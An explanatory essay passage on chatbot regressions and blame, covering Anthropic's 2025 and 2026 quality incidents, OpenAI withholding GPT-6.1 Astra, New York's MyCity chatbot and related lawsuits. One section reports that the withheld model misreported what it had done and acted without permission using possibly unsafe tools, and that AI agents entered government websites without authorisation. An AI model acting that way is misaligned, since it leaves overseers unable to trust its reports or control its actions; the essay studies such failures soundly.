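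The misrouted requests went to servers Anthropic had set up for very long contexts, which gave worse replies when the context was short. At first this affected 0.8% of requests to Sonnet 4. On 29 August a routine change to load balancing, the way a service spreads work among its servers, sent many more requests to the wrong servers. In the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests were misrouted. About 30% of Claude Code's users had at least one message misrouted. Some had many, because a conversation that had reached the wrong server tended to stay there.

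A test of reply quality could easily miss the early stage. As a rough illustration, suppose the right servers answer 90% of test questions correctly and the wrong ones 70%. With 0.8% of requests misrouted, the overall rate falls by only 0.16 percentage points, and detecting that would take about 555,000 independent trials before the change and as many after it. With 16% misrouted, the rate falls by 3.2 points, and detecting that would take about 1,570 trials before and 1,570 after. Yet at either stage, a user whose whole conversation went to a wrong server would get three times as many wrong answers as usual.

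The second fault came from a configuration error on the TPU servers. A technique for speeding up the software occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context, so a user who asked a question in English might see a Thai greeting in the middle of the answer. The fault affected only Anthropic's own service, not customers who used Claude through Amazon or Google.

Claude's probabilities were in BF16, but the compiler, which translates the engineers' code for the chip, converted some steps to a 32-bit format to save time. Different parts of the system could therefore rank different tokens as most likely, and the most likely token sometimes disappeared from the list. Anthropic discovered this in December 2024, when it happened at temperature zero, and added a workaround.

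On 26 August 2025, its engineers deployed what they believed was a proper fix and removed the workaround. But the workaround had also been hiding a bug in "approximate top-k", a shortcut that finds the most likely tokens without sorting the whole list. The shortcut returned completely wrong results for certain batch sizes and configurations.

If this bug makes the software drop "Yes", the most likely opening for the shoe shop's chatbot, "No" and "Maybe" share all the probability. At a temperature of 1, the chance of "No" then rises from about a quarter to about 73%, even though the model's scores haven't changed. Ordinary rounding changes the top choice only when the leading options have nearly equal scores, but this bug could discard a strong favourite.

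The bug was also very hard to reproduce. Its effects depended on which operations ran before and after the faulty one, and even on whether engineers had turned on debugging tools. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next, which can also happen when there is no bug.

Anthropic normally tested changes with benchmarks, safety evaluations and spot checks by engineers, and released them to small canary groups first. Users still began to complain about the decline in early August, but the company could not at first tell their complaints from the usual variation in feedback, and opened an investigation only towards the end of the month. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with the load-balancing change.

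Anthropic gives several reasons for the delay. Its evaluations were noisy, and Claude often recovered from isolated mistakes, so the final answer could still pass. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported. The three faults also overlapped and produced different symptoms on different platforms. The company's public incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), records that Anthropic had identified the causes by 12 September and closed the incident on 17 September.

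For most of these faults, the correct behavior was exact enough for a test to check without judging the quality of a reply. A short request belongs on a short-context server. The shortcut's list of likely tokens should match the list from a full sort, at least at the top. A simple rule can flag Thai letters in an answer to an English question, and Anthropic has since added tests for unexpected characters. Comparing the token lists would have been less certain to catch the bug, because the test would have had to include the batch sizes that triggered it.

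Anthropic also replaced the shortcut with an exact method that is slightly slower. It developed evaluations that more reliably distinguish working versions from broken ones, and promised to run quality checks continuously on the live service and to build tools for investigating complaints while protecting users' privacy.

Anthropic said that it never lowers quality because of demand, the time of day or server load. Users had some reason to suspect otherwise, because a change in how it distributed load had accidentally made replies worse. The company's first description was also milder than its later one. In its notice of 9 September, it said that the longest fault had affected "a small percentage" of Sonnet 4 requests (Willison, 2025, *Anthropic status*). It did not report the peak of 16% until its fuller account eight days later.

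### Claude Code, March and April 2026

Anthropic's programming assistant got worse in spring 2026 after three changes to the software around the model. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* gives the dates.

On 4 March Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort, which controls how long the model works on a problem before it answers, from high to medium. At high effort, some users had waited so long that the program seemed frozen. Anthropic's tests predicted fairly well that the model would be slightly less intelligent but much faster on most tasks at medium effort. The company misjudged how users would weigh speed against intelligence. It told them about the change and later made the setting easier to find, but most stayed on the default and many complained. It restored high effort on 7 April.

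On 26 March, Anthropic introduced the bug that made Claude Code forgetful. The company meant to clear old reasoning from idle sessions, because the server no longer had it in its cache and processing it again would take a lot of computation. Because of the bug, every later request in such a session made the server discard all but the latest block of reasoning. If the user sent a message while the assistant was in the middle of a job, the assistant could lose even the reasoning for that job and would then continue with less and less record of why it had started. Each deletion also changed the stored text, so the server had to process more of it afresh, which is probably why some users reached their usage limits sooner than they expected.

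This change had passed human and automated reviews, several kinds of automated test, and everyday use by Anthropic's staff. The bug appeared only after an idle hour, and two unrelated experiments made it harder to detect. One of them hid it in most sessions, even when staff tested the public version. Anthropic took more than a week to find the cause and released a fix on 10 April. It later had two of its models review the faulty code. Opus 4.7 found the bug when it had all the relevant code, and Opus 4.6 did not.

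An ordinary regression test could have caught the bug without a language model. The test would set the clock forward by an hour, send three messages, and check whether the third request still contained the model's reasoning about the first message. The difficulty was in thinking of this case, since the correct result is exact and the same on every run.

Six days after that repair, Anthropic added the instruction to be less wordy. The instruction limited the assistant to 25 words between tool calls (the steps in which it reads files or runs programs) and 100 words in its final reply, unless the task needed more. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no decline. After complaints, the company removed lines from the prompt one by one and used a wider set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop with both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction on 20 April.

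A word limit may make code worse because the text a model writes between steps becomes part of the context for the next step. Anthropic had observed that Opus 4.7's wordiness made it better at hard problems. Anyone who runs many evaluations will find a few that fall by chance, which weakens the 3% figure as evidence, though chance is less likely because the score fell with two models. A real decline of that size would also be easy to miss, because detecting it reliably takes well over a thousand trials per version.

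To anyone reading the complaints, the three changes looked like a general, inconsistent decline, because they affected different users or models and ran at different times. The lower effort lasted 34 days, the memory bug 15 and the word limit 4. The first two overlapped for nearly two weeks, while none of the three was active between 10 and 16 April. Anthropic's own evaluations did not reproduce the problems at first, and it says specific, repeatable examples from users made the repairs possible.

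Anthropic promised that more of its staff would use the same version as the public. It also promised to run a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to the system prompt, and to test the effect of individual lines. Changes that might reduce intelligence would go to users gradually, after a waiting period. These reforms may not prevent every known regression. In the case of the effort setting, Anthropic had already found the decline in testing and accepted it.

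### A regression that OpenAI stopped

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to put into ChatGPT and its coding assistant Codex in October. The model was better than its predecessors at writing and at completing difficult tasks without help. But Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it had regressed in two ways (Zeff, 2026, *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*). It was less honest with users about what it had and hadn't done, and more likely to continue without asking permission, sometimes with outside tools that might be unsafe.

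Jain's statement in the Milwaukee Sun's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* suggests that the model's gains and losses may have had the same cause. The model was less lazy than its predecessor, but "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authority and reporting its work. A model that gives up less easily may also be less likely to stop and ask. A single average score could have hidden the decline behind the improvement, as it did in Ma and colleagues' prompt tests.

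In 2025, OpenAI wrote in its account of the GPT-4o update that it used its tests for deception more to follow overall progress than to block a release, and promised to change that. The decision on GPT-6.1 Astra is consistent with the promise. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT‑6 Astra* had also described an alignment evaluation that could block a model even from internal use.

The company knew what to look for, though. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that a week before the announcement, the company had paused the training of its most advanced models after disclosing that AI agents had exceeded their instructions and entered government websites without authorisation. With GPT-4o, it had no test for the fault that mattered. The 2026 case is therefore good evidence that a company can stop a regression it has decided to measure, but little evidence that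 it can stop faults nobody has thought of. SecureBio had the same kind of success when it discovered that an early variant of GPT-6.2 Astra had stopped refusing dangerous requests.

### The ten changes by cause

| Cause | Changes that reached the public | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Inherent randomness | None | 0 |
| Training | GPT-4o update, April 2025 | 1 |
| Prompt edit | Grok, February 2025; Grok, May 2025; Claude Code's word limit, April 2026 | 3 |
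| Software fault that altered the prompt | Grok, July 2025 | 1 |
| Other software fault | Claude's misrouted requests, corrupted output and lost tokens, August 2025; Claude Code's memory bug, March 2026 | 4 |
| Deliberate change to a setting | Claude Code's lower reasoning effort, March 2026 | 1 |

Nondeterminism caused none of the four cases, which include all ten changes, but it probably delayed the diagnosis in Anthropic's two. The clearest example is the lost token, where the same prompt could succeed and then fail. In both years, Anthropic also had trouble telling early complaints from normal variation in feedback, some of which presumably reflects chance differences between replies. But the memory bug took so long to find mainly because of the idle hour and the two experiments. Grok's replies and ChatGPT's flattery were so conspicuous that people soon noticed them despite the randomness.

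Five of the ten changes involved a software fault, and an ordinary test could have checked at least three of these against an exact right answer. The model's unpredictability is a poor explanation for a request that went to the wrong server. It better explains the GPT-4o update, where separate improvements combined in a way that OpenAI had not expected, but even there it lacked a test for a known risk.

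These ten changes are a selected sample, so the counts can't show how common each cause is. Companies tend to explain a failure after many people have complained about it, and the company giving the explanation has the most to lose. Six of the ten changes are Anthropic's, which may only mean that it publishes more detailed reports. Regressions that testing stops seldom become public, so nobody can work out from such accounts what share gets through.

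The count for randomness is zero partly because companies treat a fault as an incident, and investigate it, when something has changed. If the shoe shop's chatbot gives a quarter of its customers the wrong answer from its first day, nothing has regressed and nobody writes a report. The verdicts that switched between identical requests in Suzuki's experiment would not appear in this table either, although a wrong verdict could do as much harm as any fault listed there.

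## Does the youth of the technology excuse its errors?

Knowing what caused a chatbot's failure doesn't settle how much blame its makers and operators deserve. Some have defended themselves by pointing out that the technology is new and that new technologies go wrong at first. This defence can mean that releasing the chatbot was right despite the harm, or that releasing it was a mistake for which nobody deserves much blame.

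### Excuses and justifications

In *A Plea for Excuses* (1956), the British philosopher J. L. Austin distinguished justifications from excuses. Someone who justifies an act accepts responsibility for it but denies that it was bad, while someone who excuses it admits that it was bad but denies full responsibility. In Austin's example, a person who dropped a tea tray could justify it by saying that the crash prevented an emotional scene, or excuse it by saying that there was a wasp.

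Suppose the shoe shop's chatbot wrongly tells a customer that a worn pair can't be returned, and the customer throws the shoes away. The owner could justify using the chatbot by arguing that it helps a hundred customers for every one it misleads. That justification depends on the benefits, the harms and the alternatives. Or the owner could admit that the shop failed the customer but offer the excuse that nobody yet knows how to make such programs reliable. Whether that excuse holds depends on what the owner could have known and done.

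Both defences can clear someone of blame, though Baron notes in *Excuses, Excuses* that philosophers have found it hard to agree on exactly how they differ. Austin observed that few excuses get anyone out of trouble completely. Most replace a serious charge with a lesser one, as when someone who has broken a dish pleads clumsiness. A developer who says "We released it before we understood it" is making this kind of excuse, denying any intention to mislead but admitting haste.

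### New York City's chatbot

On 16 October 2023, New York City launched a chatbot for small businesses as part of MyCity, its project to bring city services together online. The chatbot ran on Microsoft's AI service and drew on more than 2,000 of the city's web pages. According to the City of New York's *Transcript* (2023) of the launch, Mayor Eric Adams promised that the chatbot would give "accurate and correct information" because it would use only sources the city knew to be accurate. Kevin Kim, the commissioner for small business services, promised owners "No more Googling".

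Restricting the sources does not guarantee correct answers, because the model can still misstate what a page says.

On 29 March 2024, The Markup and THE CITY reported that the chatbot was advising businesses to break the law. It said employers could take a share of their workers' tips, shops could refuse cash, and landlords could turn away tenants who pay with housing vouchers. The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active Despite Widespread Evidence* (2024) also describes answers that changed. When a lawyer asked whether tenants could withhold rent if the landlord didn't make repairs, the chatbot answered with a firm "no". Reporters then asked the same question twice in the same words, and neither reply resembled the one the lawyer got. They suspected that the city was altering the chatbot, though ordinary variation between calls could also explain the differences.

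Adams and his aides defended the chatbot at a press conference on 2 April, recorded in the City of New York's *Transcript* (2024). Adams said that any technology has to go into the real environment "to iron out the kinks", and compared the chatbot to self-driving cars being tested. Ingrid Lewis-Martin, the mayor's chief adviser, compared it to MapQuest, an early online map service that had sent drivers the wrong way at first and was now "almost perfected". Deputy Mayor Maria Torres-Springer called the chatbot a pilot and pointed to a disclaimer on the page.

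The city kept the chatbot online for almost two more years. In January 2026 the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, called it "functionally unusable" and said cutting it could save money. By 4 February the city had taken it down, writing that its "beta test has ended", according to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026). Mamdani was blaming Adams for a budget gap at the time, so his description is a politician's criticism of a rival rather than a measurement of how well the chatbot worked.

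City Hall's defence is unusually clear. Rakesh Malhotra, whose company worked on the chatbot, made a similar one at a panel in March 2024, saying that new technology "comes with some risk". The AI companies mostly explain their own failures differently. OpenAI admitted that releasing the flattering GPT-4o update was "the wrong call", and xAI apologised for Grok's antisemitic posts. The Financial Times article in The Irish Times reports that some saw Grok's outbursts as expected teething problems, but it doesn't name them or attribute the view to xAI.

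### "Nobody could have foreseen that answer"

We usually excuse people who could not have known what their actions would lead to, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* observes. Matthias (2004) builds on this idea in *The responsibility gap*, arguing that people are responsible for an outcome only if they know the relevant facts and have enough control over what happens. The maker of a learning machine can't predict or control everything it does, so Matthias concludes that it would be unjust to hold the maker responsible for some of the machine's actions. The operator may have no more control than the maker. The responsibility gap is the set of harms for which nobody has enough control to be blamed.

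One of Matthias's examples is a lift that learns the traffic patterns of an office tower. It leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and the executive misses an important meeting. The manufacturer may be able to prove that the lift's average waiting time will eventually approach the best possible, but could not have predicted this wait.

The usual reply is that people can foresee a kind of failure without foreseeing each instance. New York's officials could have known that the chatbot would sometimes misstate the law, even if they couldn't have known which café owner would get the wrong advice about tips, or when. At the launch, Adams named misinformation as one of the dangers of AI. At the March 2024 panel, Kim mentioned an Air Canada chatbot whose wrong answer about bereavement refunds had led to a lawsuit, and said "That can't happen to government."

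The city could also have estimated the error rate. If a chatbot gets 10% of common legal questions wrong, a tester who asks 50 different ones has a 99.5% chance of finding at least one error, assuming the errors are independent. Grok's hate speech was also foreseeable. In NYU Tandon's *Grok controversies raise questions about moderating, regulating AI content*, the computer scientist Julia Stoyanovich compares it to the failure of Microsoft's chatbot Tay in 2016 and says the problem is bound to occur without deliberate safeguards.

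Matthias anticipated an appeal to statistics. He writes that knowing 97% of lifts perform close to their best is no guarantee against errors, so it doesn't answer the question of responsibility. He is right about the executive's wait, which the manufacturer could not have predicted from any failure rate. But a manufacturer can judge from a failure rate whether the lifts are fit to sell. In a footnote, Matthias concedes that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling them without properly advertising the dangers, and calls this "a different point". With chatbots, it is usually the main point, as it was for MyCity's critics, who objected to the decision to put the chatbot on a government website and leave it there.

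Most chatbots also fit the theory less well than the lift does. The lift keeps learning while people use it, so nobody can test today how it will behave next month. A chatbot's weights usually stay the same between updates, so an operator can sample replies from the version customers will use. Matthias's argument is more convincing for failures too rare to appear in any practical test, and for changes a provider makes without telling the operator.

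But foreseeing a kind of harm isn't enough for blame. Every driver knows that cars sometimes kill people, yet we blame drivers for an accident only if they failed to take reasonable care. A technology's youth can still matter, because what counts as reasonable care depends partly on which precautions people have already discovered.

### "Some faults appear only in use"

Adams's main defence was that the early errors were justified, because finding and repairing them makes the product better for everyone. Adams argued that some faults will appear only after release, since no laboratory can reproduce everything that real users will do. "You can't stay in the lab forever," Adams said. OpenAI makes a more developed case for what it calls iterative deployment, a policy of releasing successive systems, learning from how people use and misuse them, and giving society time to adapt.

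The claim about hidden faults is partly true. Even OpenAI's simulation of GPT-5.4's release, which used real conversations, badly underestimated one kind of deception. In *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology*, the philosopher Ibo van de Poel (2015) gives a general reason to expect such surprises, one that the writer David Collingridge described in 1980. While a technology is new, people can change it easily but don't know how it will affect society. By the time they know, so much may depend on the technology that it is hard to change. Van de Poel proposes introducing it gradually and treating the introduction as an experiment on society.

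This supports only a limited release. OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages in 2019, starting with the smallest version. Canary releases let a large provider learn a lot while exposing few users to errors. They work less well for a business as small as the shoe shop, but the shop could at least have a person read the replies and start with customers who know they are in a trial.

The city could have found MyCity's faults before releasing it to the public. Reporters found them by asking basic questions about tips, cash and rent, and city staff who enforce those rules could have asked the same questions. Deputy Mayor Fabien Levy complained that many of the reporters' questions had nothing to do with small businesses. Even if he was right, people don't always use technologies as engineers expect, a point made in *Assessing the artificially intelligent workplace*, which applies van de Poel's framework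 to AI at work. Adams also agreed that a question about telling staff of schedule changes did concern small businesses.

The argument is even weaker once the error is known. The day after the press conference, the chatbot was still telling users that bosses could take a cut of tips, according to StateScoop's *After giving wrong answers, NYC chatbot to stay online for testing*. The city knew of this error, so it had little to learn from letting the chatbot repeat it to more users. It could have blocked the topic or shown users the relevant web page instead. Rebecca Williams of the American Civil Liberties Union called leaving the chatbot online "inexcusable", and Stoyanovich called it "reckless and irresponsible" in NYU Tandon's *NYC’s AI chatbot was caught telling businesses to break the law*.

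This justification is also in tension with the excuse that nobody could have foreseen the errors. Anyone who releases a product to discover its errors expects it to make some, and should therefore have a plan for the people it harms.

### People who never agreed to take part

If a release is an experiment, the people it affects are its subjects. A European expert group warned in 2007 that governments and companies might be enrolling citizens as experimental subjects "without negotiation". The people at risk from the MyCity chatbot included waiters who might lose their tips and tenants with housing vouchers, and many of these people may never have heard of it.

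Medical researchers ask each subject for informed consent. Van de Poel argues that this practice doesn't transfer well to technology. It can be impossible to identify everyone a technology will affect, and requiring each person's consent would let one person block something that benefits millions. People also can't give informed consent to risks that nobody knows about yet. Van de Poel instead derives sixteen conditions from four principles of medical ethics. The table summarises these conditions and compares them with what happened in New York.

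| Principle | Conditions | MyCity |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid harm | First use other reasonable ways to learn about the risks; monitor results while protecting privacy; be able and willing to adapt or stop; contain risks; expand gradually; stay flexible; don't weaken society's ability to cope with surprises | Basic questions exposed serious errors after release; the city kept the chatbot open to the public while making repairs |
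| Do good | Have reason to expect social benefits; make clear who is responsible for what | Owners could get quick answers at any hour; two city departments, a contractor and Microsoft's service all played a part |
| Respect autonomy | Inform people; get approval from a democratically legitimate body; let people influence the experiment and withdraw from it | An elected government approved the project and invited feedback; owners could stop using the chatbot, but their workers and tenants couldn't withdraw |
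| Be just | Protect vulnerable people; share risks and benefits fairly; make harm reversible or compensate for it | Owners stood to save time, while workers and tenants carried much of the risk |

Van de Poel treats each condition as a duty that stronger moral reasons can override, and expects people to revise the conditions with experience. MyCity did better than most commercial chatbots on one of them, because voters could replace the government that ran it, and they did. Adams also accepted in principle that a trial might show that a product has to be taken down altogether. But he didn't say what level of error would require that, so it is hard to tell whether he was willing to stop or determined to continue.

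Van de Poel also explains when a technology stops being experimental, which affects how long its newness can excuse its errors. The answer depends on people's experience of using it, which can be extensive for one effect and limited for another. After more than fifty years of nuclear power, he writes, the plants are no longer experimental in some respects, but storing waste for 10,000 years still is. Similarly, nobody has decades of evidence about how chatbots affect the way people learn or form friendships, but by 2026 there is ample experience of chatbots stating false things confidently, so an operator can't call that risk experimental.

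### "The benefits outweigh the early harms"

Early cars and aeroplanes killed people, and few now wish that governments had banned them. A defender of chatbots can argue that their benefits are likewise large and lasting, that the early harms are smaller than the benefits, and that delay would deprive people of those benefits. Torres-Springer made part of this case when she said it would be a disservice to New Yorkers for the city to give up on the technology because it was hard. A business owner who can't afford a lawyer might otherwise wait half an hour on the phone, or get no advice at all.

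The comparison with aviation is weakest on who bore the risk. The first people to die in aeroplanes were mostly pilots and passengers who had chosen to fly, such as Thomas Selfridge, an army officer who died in 1908 in a crash of a plane flown by Orville Wright. Cars are a closer match because they also killed people who had not chosen the risk, such as Bridget Driscoll, a pedestrian hit by a car in London in 1896.

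Chatbots, like cars, can harm people who don't use them. Suppose 100 restaurant owners ask a chatbot whether they can keep some of the tips. It answers 95 of them correctly and saves them half an hour each, or 47.5 hours in total. It misleads the other five, who each take money from four workers. The owners get the benefit and 20 workers lose money, even if someone judges the total benefit to be greater than the harm. Anyone who justifies the errors by comparing totals has to explain why that is fair, or at least how the workers will get their money back.

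A chatbot fault can also expose far more people than a fault in an early aeroplane, which endangered the few people aboard and perhaps some on the ground. When OpenAI released the flattering version of GPT-4o, ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users. A fault that reached all of them and seriously harmed one in 100,000 in the first week would harm 5,000 people. However, a provider that acts quickly can withdraw a faulty chatbot within days, whereas a car maker has to recall every car.

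Adams's comparison with self-driving cars works against him. At the time, New York required a licensed driver at the wheel when companies tested such cars on public roads. MyCity's chatbot answered business owners directly, with nobody to correct a wrong answer before it did harm.

A chatbot's benefits could still justify releasing it with a known rate of errors if it explains regulations more accurately than the alternatives, at an hour when no office is open. But the operator would have to measure that rate and compare it with the error rates of the website and the telephone line. Potential benefits also can't justify errors that the operator could easily have prevented.

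### "The errors will fade as the technology matures"

There is good evidence that some errors become rarer. In Kelly and colleagues' tests, recent models did better than their predecessors, and stray characters in a prompt did far less harm to leading commercial models than to a small older one.

A product can improve on average and still get worse for some users. Ma and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 updates turned some right answers into wrong ones even when overall accuracy rose. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra partly because it had become less honest while getting better at difficult tasks. In Suzuki's tests, Claude Haiku 5.5 changed its verdicts more often than the older Haiku 4.5, though only the older model ran at temperature zero.

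MyCity improved a little. When the magazine Entrepreneur tested the chatbot in the week of the press conference, it answered some of the reporters' questions correctly but said the city's minimum wage was $15 an hour, though the wage had risen to $16 that January. The Markup reported that the city corrected more answers over time but also appeared to narrow the range of questions the chatbot would accept. Refusing a question is safer than answering it wrongly, but it falls short of the "best chatbot system on the globe" that Adams had promised. MapQuest is also a convenient comparison because it survived. Products that never become reliable tend to disappear, as MyCity did, and people rarely cite them as examples of what happens to new technologies.

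Even a steep fall in the error rate may not reduce the number of people harmed. If a chatbot gets 5% of 100,000 questions wrong one year and 1% of a million questions wrong a few years later, its errors have doubled from 5,000 to 10,000.

The larger difficulty is moral, because a future improvement does nothing for the waiter who loses tips this month. If errors will fade soon, that can even be a reason to wait, since a short delay sacrifices little and avoids the worst of the harm. A defender can reply that the errors fade only because people use the product and report its faults. That reply relies on Adams's argument about learning from use and has the same limits. It supports a small, well-monitored trial and prompt repairs.

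The prediction also has no end date. Adams said that even an excellent product is "never perfect", so an operator who could blame errors on the technology's newness after every update would always have an excuse.

### "Users were warned"

A warning can shift some responsibility to the user, because people who know that a chatbot makes mistakes and choose to rely on it anyway have accepted some of the risk. This is fair when the warning is clear, the user can act on it, and the user is the one harmed by a wrong answer. For example, a bad film recommendation does little harm to the person who asked for it.

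MyCity's warning fell short on all three counts. Before the investigation, a note on the page warned that the chatbot "may occasionally produce incorrect, harmful or biased content". But the city had promised correct information when it launched the chatbot, so a user who saw both statements had to guess which to believe. The city added advice to double-check the answers and not to use them as legal or professional advice only after the report. When a reporter then asked the chatbot whether its answers were suitable as professional business advice, it said yes.

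The advice to check every answer also takes away most of the reason for using the chatbot. Kim had told owners they would no longer need to go from page to page, but an owner who followed the new advice would still have to. An owner who didn't check had little chance of spotting an error, because people ask such questions when they don't know the law, and a general warning that some answers are wrong doesn't identify which ones.

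The warning did even less for workers and tenants. A waiter whose employer took a share of the tips had probably never seen the page, let alone accepted its terms. Williams of the ACLU added that such harm is hard to measure, because people who receive a wrong answer about their rights may not exercise those rights. An operator may then receive few complaints and conclude that the warning is working.

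Warnings can still help when they are specific. Users would learn more from "This chatbot gets about one in ten questions about tenancy law wrong" than from "responses may be inaccurate", and the operator would have to measure the error rate before publishing it. If the operator were unwilling to publish such a warning, that would be a good reason not to offer advice about tenancy law.

### Treating bugs as inevitable

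Long before chatbots, people used the difficulty of programming to explain away harm. In *Accountability in a computerized society*, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum (1996) identified four barriers to holding anyone accountable for computer errors. Many people contribute to a system, so it is hard to tell who caused a fault. People blame the computer. Companies own software but disclaim liability for it. People also treat bugs as inevitable and therefore nobody's fault.

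Nissenbaum, following the philosopher Joel Feinberg, holds that people are to blame for harm they caused through a faulty action. Some bugs may be inevitable in any large program, but that doesn't make each particular bug inevitable or show that the programmers took care. In the 1980s, a radiotherapy machine called the Therac-25 gave several patients massive overdoses. According to Ethics Unwrapped's *Therac-25*, people used the idea that software always has bugs as cover for careless programming, too little testing and missing safety features.

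Nissenbaum returned to the subject with Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022), in *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society*. They concede that the excuse is more plausible for machine learning than for ordinary software. A model that learns from data will make some errors however well its developers do their work, and some experts would call this a feature of the method. But people can then use the excuse for errors that the method doesn't explain. Suppose a developer promises that a program will recognise skin cancer with 94% accuracy. If it does, the wrong diagnoses are part of what the developer promised. If its accuracy drops well below that in use, the cause may be negligence or a change in the patients, and calling the drop a "bug" can stop people from finding out.

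According to the paper, errors that were once unavoidable can become avoidable. When a new tool makes a certain kind of bug easy to find, leaving that bug in a program becomes careless. Nondeterminism is starting to become avoidable in the same way, because making output repeatable now slows a model far less than it did in 2025. A provider that serves doctors or courts would need a better reason than the slowdown for not offering repeatable output.

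The newness of a technology excuses only the errors that come from what people don't yet know about it. That excuse doesn't cover ordinary lapses such as the bypassed review at xAI or Claude's misrouted requests.

### Why volatility can call for more care

If chatbots are known to be volatile, their unpredictability can count against the operator. The care that people owe others generally increases with the chance and severity of harm, so operators who know that a chatbot is volatile should take more precautions than they would with a predictable program. Similarly, we expect the owner of a dog known to bite without warning to muzzle it, even though nobody can predict when it will bite.

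Malhotra came close to this position at the same panel, saying that people should expect bumps and must be "judicious" about how they introduce AI. The two statements are consistent if expecting bumps means preparing for them.

Operators can reduce harm even when nobody can control the output, which answers the objection that extra care would be pointless. MyCity could have quoted the city's own text on tips and cash instead of composing an answer, or passed difficult questions to staff. Neither measure requires anyone to predict what the model will write. A stronger objection is that strict standards would keep useful products away from people who need them, and protect large companies that can afford more testing. This is a reason to match the precautions to the stakes. A chatbot that writes birthday poems needs very little of the testing required for one on a government website that tells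 employers what they owe their workers.

### When youth reduces blame

The technology's youth reduces blame most when nobody in the field had seen that kind of failure before and the available tests could not have revealed it at a reasonable cost. The operator must also have looked for faults, limited the number of people exposed, described the product honestly and responded quickly when a fault appeared. An operator that does all this has behaved as well as anyone could with a technology that people don't yet fully understand.

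The GPT-4o update only partly meets these conditions. OpenAI could plausibly say it didn't know how its training changes would combine, and it began to withdraw the update within days. But it had no test for a risk its staff had already discussed, so the newness of the technology explains only some of the failure.

The technology's youth does little to excuse an error that is of a well-known kind, that a few basic questions would have revealed, or that came from an ordinary lapse in management or programming. It also does little to excuse an operator that promised accuracy, or that put most of the risk on people who had no say and nothing to gain. It excuses less each time the same error recurs, because the operator has had another chance to learn.

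Even if the newness of the technology fully excuses an error, the operator may still have a duty to compensate the people harmed. A waiter who has lost $200 in tips is $200 poorer whether or not anyone was to blame. This duty follows from van de Poel's condition on compensation. Willingness to compensate is also a fair test of whether the operator believes its own defence, because if the benefits really do outweigh the harms, it can use some of them to compensate those people.

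The newness of the technology partly excuses New York City's launch of its chatbot in October 2023. ChatGPT had been public for less than a year, and governments had little experience with such tools, though the promise of correct information weakens this excuse. By 29 March 2024 at the latest, the city knew which questions the chatbot was getting wrong, so the technology's newness does not excuse the decision to keep giving the public those wrong answers.

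## How does the law treat the defence that a technology is new?

No general rule of law excuses harm because the technology that caused it is new. Newness matters only when it affects the answer to another question, mainly whether someone took reasonable care or whether anyone could have discovered the fault. The type of claim determines which question a court asks.

### Careless people and defective products

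In a negligence claim, the injured person usually has to show that the defendant owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and so caused the harm. Newness can help the defendant here, because a danger nobody knew about is hard to foresee and reasonable care can't include a test that nobody has invented.

In a strict product liability claim, the injured person has to show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm, but not that the maker was careless. A maker who tested as thoroughly as anyone could may therefore still have to pay damages. But a product's newness can affect how much safety people are entitled to expect, and some legal systems excuse a maker if nobody could have discovered the defect at the time.

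Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous advice in one conversation out of 10,000. In a negligence case, the parties would dispute whether a careful operator would have found and reduced those failures. In a strict liability case, they would dispute whether a chatbot that fails that often is safe enough to sell.

### Air Canada's chatbot

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died on 11 November 2022, and that day Moffatt looked on Air Canada's website for a flight from Vancouver to Toronto. According to the site's chatbot, travellers could claim the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even after flying. The reply linked to a page whose rule was that the fare could not be claimed after flying. Moffatt bought two tickets for C$1,630.36 and applied for the reduction within a week, but Air Canada refused it.

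In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, ordered Air Canada to pay Moffatt $650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees, over inaccurate information from its chatbot. Air Canada had argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, called this "a remarkable submission" because the chatbot was part of the airline's own website. He found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that customers had no reason to check one part of the site against another.

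Air Canada did not argue that the technology was immature. It did not tell the tribunal what kind of program the chatbot was, and the chatbot may not have used a language model, since the conversation took place almost three weeks before ChatGPT's release. The tribunal rejected the argument that a correct page elsewhere on the site was enough protection. But the decision mentions no evidence of testing or of an error rate, so it does not settle what would happen if a company proved that it had tested well and that errors were rare, and other courts do not have to follow it.

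### ChatGPT's false accusation

*Walters v. OpenAI* began when a journalist named Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit involving a gun-rights group. The summary wrongly said that the lawsuit accused Mark Walters, a radio host, of embezzling the group's money. Riehl was suspicious and established within 90 minutes that the accusation was false. Walters sued OpenAI for defamation. On 19 May 2025 Judge Tracie Cason, of a trial court in Georgia, ruled for the company without a trial, as Bar and Bench's *US court dismisses defamation case against OpenAI over inaccurate ChatGPT response* (2025) reports.

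The law professor Eric Goldman quotes the order at length in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*. Cason ruled for OpenAI on three separate grounds. First, Riehl had not believed the statement, and a reasonable reader in his position would have checked it after seeing OpenAI's repeated warnings. Second, Walters had not shown that OpenAI was at fault. Third, he had conceded that he suffered no actual damage.

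Walters argued that OpenAI was negligent to release ChatGPT when it knew the program made things up. Cason answered that a developer would then be liable for any mistaken output "no matter the care it took to reduce the risk of errors". That would be strict liability, which is not Georgia's standard for defamation. According to Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI LLC* (2025), the court accepted expert testimony, which Walters did not rebut, that OpenAI led the industry in trying to reduce such mistakes.

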